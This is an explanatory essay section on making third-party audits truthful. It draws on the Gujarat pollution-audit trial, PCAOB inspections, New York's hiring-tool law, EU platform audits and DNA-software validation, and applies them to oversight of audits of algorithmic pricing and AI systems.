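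Older kinds of auditing have the same problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from many of them. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to avoid strict ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors who hoped to sell a client other services did worse audits. Forcing companies to change auditors has had mixed results, perhaps because a new auditor brings a fresh view but knows less about the client.

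### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives makes audits more truthful comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits, not AI audits, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid.

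The old system had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

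1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but according to the repeat readings, 41% did. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, compared with 56% of the repeat readings. The reforms cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

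In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement can't be due to better audit firms. Some false reporting still continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

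About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit therefore hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

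Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this reform mattered, but its timing wasn't random. Duflo and colleagues expect some of the reforms to work poorly alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund would do little good if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

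### What would carry over to policy audits

Repeating a test is in some ways easier for a decision policy than for a factory. A factory's emissions can change in the days between two visits, but a second team can use a price table's fingerprint to confirm that it is testing exactly the same table. The threat of a repeat also works when only a modest share of audits are repeated. If each audit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who signs ten reports without running any tests has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

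| Reform in Gujarat | Possible version for price tables | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator or trade body draws the auditor from a list | The list needs enough people who understand hotel pricing |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Hotels pay into a fund, which pays the same for good and bad reports | The work varies more between policies than between plants |
| Repeating 20% of readings | A second team reruns the tests with new random seeds | If both teams use the same simulator, both get its errors |
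| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for matching the second team's results | The bonus rewards agreement even when both teams are wrong |

In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places using the same method, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Some claims about a policy are just as easy to check, such as the claim that every new price is within $40 of the last approved one. But two competent auditors can disagree about whether a simulator resembles the real market or whether the benchmark policy suits the hotel. Paying them to agree would encourage each to guess the other's answer.

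Auditors should therefore be paid for accuracy only on claims that a rerun can settle. For other claims, a supervisor could test auditors with planted faults, since it knows where they are. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which the supervisor randomly changes what the auditor has to report on and checks whether the report reflects the change.

The Gujarat reforms also relied on a regulator that acted when it learned of problems. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A hotel chain with a bad pricing audit faces no comparable penalty, so a more truthful report might not lead it to fix the policy.

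### Inspecting the firms that audit company accounts

In financial auditing, the client still pays the auditor, but many countries have added a public supervisor. The American one is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and had paid its auditor for consulting as well as for the audits. The PCAOB inspects a selection of the largest firms' audits every year and publishes its findings.

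Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors that the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it wasn't allowed to inspect, most of which audited foreign companies. Another study found that inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the auditors could explain part of the results.

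The best-known measure is the "Part I.A deficiency rate", the share of inspected audits in which inspectors judged that the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the combined rate for the four largest firms as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that it then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors found faults in an even larger share of the brokerage firm audits they inspected, 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

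CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the improvement at the largest firms. If the deficiency rate had kept falling as it did between 2022 and 2024, it would have reached 17% in 2025, not 8%. The PCAOB published a staff study with the previous year's results but offered no such explanation for the 2025 results. Some of the changes were also abrupt. At Ernst & Young, deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to 3 out of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

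The PCAOB itself was changing at the time. The government forced out its chair in July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51, while its fines fell by half. Ellis (2026) adds that it lost part of its budget under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. These changes don't prove that inspections became more lenient. The rate had more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and a sudden change in the auditors' own work doesn't seem to fully explain that either.

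Even a stable deficiency rate would be limited evidence of whether audits are truthful. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, adds that inspection findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspectors mostly review the auditor's evidence, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again.

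A supervisor of policy audits could avoid some of this dispute by testing its own inspectors each year on audit files with known faults. If the inspectors found as many of those faults as before while the deficiency rate fell, the fall would be stronger evidence that the audits had improved.

### New York's hiring law and the EU's platform audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The employer has to publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

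The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. They also give employers broad discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for published audits from 391 employers, and the students found only 18. Jin, Asemota and colleagues point out in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) that employers' discretion makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is complying. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may have a tool that the law doesn't cover.

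The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement of its audit law in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that an audit law achieves little if nobody properly checks whether the audits exist.

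The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their ranking systems are also decision policies, because they determine what each user sees. Every year, each platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The auditor can't base its fee on the result, sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, publish the report, and respond to any recommendations.

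Raji and colleagues criticised the draft Act for calling auditors independent even though the platform chose and paid them, and the final Act kept that arrangement. The Act has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. The European Commission receives the reports and can investigate the platforms, so a false report might be discovered, but nobody routinely repeats a share of the auditors' tests.

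### How often do AI audits have an outside auditor?

New York and the EU at least require an outsider, which appears unusual among published AI audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits that look beyond a single model to how the parts of a system work together. Most of these audits had no independent outside auditor, and nearly 75% used an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

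Davis and colleagues link the reliance on insiders to access, because developers and managers can see data and settings that outsiders can't. Over half of the documents didn't explicitly describe an auditor's role. Audits often divided the work among developers, subject experts and users without making clear who was responsible for the result.

The review is good evidence that researchers have paid little attention to the auditor's independence, but weaker evidence about what companies do now. About two-thirds of the documents in it propose a way to audit instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so it probably missed many commercial audits. It also covered only one kind of audit.

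### When an audit meets the standard but tests too little

Supervisors often check an audit against a written standard, which is useful only if the standard is strict enough. Jin and colleagues' main study shows how a standard can fall short. US crime laboratories use software to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to it with the probability if the suspect didn't. A laboratory has to test the software before using it, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should include.

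Jin and colleagues examined five test reports from four laboratories, all for the same program, STRmix. All five could count as compliant if they read every ambiguous requirement as generously as possible. Yet the tests had serious gaps:

- **Human input.** The analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample. In New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, but two other laboratories gave the software the true number in their main tests.
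- **No pass mark.** Maryland's laboratory found false-negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected", without having stated what it expected.
- **Small samples.** The same laboratory tested whether repeated runs gave consistent results on a single four-person mixture.
- **No limits on use.** None of the reports used the errors it found to rule out types of sample that the software handled badly.

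The software's developer also appears to have done part of the work. According to a memo in Colorado's report, the developer submitted the summary and data for the laboratory's own audit.

The standard allows all this partly because its wording requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, which they can do without measuring much. A hotel-pricing standard that told auditors to "consider weak markets" would have the same weakness. It would be better to require them to run at least 1,000 weak-market episodes and compare the revenue with a limit set beforehand.

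The study doesn't show that an official assessor would have passed all five audits. Only one of the laboratories claimed to comply, and three of the reports were older than the standard. Five reports are also a small sample, since 91 American laboratories use the program. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional stake in the debate. Even so, the difference between complying with the standard and testing well matters in practice, because a court has already counted compliance in favour of admitting this kind of evidence.

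### What accreditation adds

Accreditation is a check on the organisation that does the auditing. In the main international scheme for AI, a company sets up an AI management system that follows the standard ISO/IEC 42001, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A certification body audits that system and issues a certificate. A national accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which covers matters such as impartiality, auditors' competence and the time spent on an audit.

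Suppose an accredited body has certified a hotel chain's system for managing AI. The certificate is evidence that a competent outsider found a working process, perhaps including a rule that someone must review each new price table. It covers the management system and not each policy the system produces, so it isn't evidence that the current table is any good. The chain also still chooses and pays the certification body.

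Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every audit scheme they surveyed where the audited party chose and paid an outside auditor. They prefer accreditation to government licences for AI auditors because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services and has an uncertain effect on quality. There is better evidence for training. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

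### Two proposals for an oversight body

Raji and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both want something like the PCAOB for AI audits, but they have different audits in mind.

| | Raji and colleagues, 2022 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audits | Algorithmic systems in general | Companies that build the most capable AI models |
| Form of the body | Part of a public agency, or a separate public-interest institution | A non-profit body whose standards need government approval |
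| Possible auditors | Many kinds, including journalists, law firms and public-interest groups | Accredited specialists, with limited roles for others |
| Choice and payment | A regulator or accreditation body chooses, or a central fund pays | No model chosen yet; options include insurers, public funds and industry levies |
| Control of auditors | Rules on independence, and discipline for breaking them | Inspections, repeat audits, fines and loss of accreditation |
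| Publication | A register of all audits, at least in summary | Public summaries, with full reports for company boards and some regulators |

Raji and colleagues' proposal fits edited decision policies better because it covers the lender or hotel that uses an algorithm as well as the company that built the model. They also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which could help the body decide whom to audit first. Brundage and colleagues' proposal has more detail on checking the auditors, and the repeat audits they suggest resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat.

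The biggest difference is over who pays the auditors. Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat trial to support central funding. Brundage and colleagues also see a serious risk in letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend a specific alternative. In January 2026, they called for progress on this by the end of the year. Their caution is reasonable for audits that cost millions and require rare skills. For routine audits of price tables or credit rules, where many operators need similar work, the Gujarat model is worth a trial now.

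### Cost, scarce auditors, capture and box-ticking

Supervision is expensive. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying for audits, and the repeat readings cost extra. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the law that created the PCAOB. A small hotel couldn't justify a similar expense to have its prices checked. Supervision can also draw effort away from more important work. Public grades for restaurants, for example, took up inspectors' time that could have gone to serious hazards.

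There may not be enough auditors either. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because 42 audit firms were active in the first year and more of them volunteered than the trial needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of the most capable AI systems. Strict independence rules would shrink that pool, since many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks. More people have the skills to audit a price table, so the shortage should be less severe there.

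Capture means that a supervisor comes to serve the industry or politicians instead of the public. To guard against it, Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing the board. The recent changes at the PCAOB show why they worry about governments as well as companies. A new government can replace a supervisor's leaders and cut its budget without changing any rules on auditors' independence.

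Detailed standards can also turn an audit into box-ticking. Raji and colleagues cite research in which very detailed accounting standards made auditors complacent and less able to deal with unusual cases. But the DNA software study shows that vague standards let an audit pass with very little testing. A sensible compromise is to require every audit to state certain facts, such as the pass mark, the range of cases and who ran each test, and to let the auditor choose the methods. A second team can then repeat the work and check whether the auditor did what the report describes.
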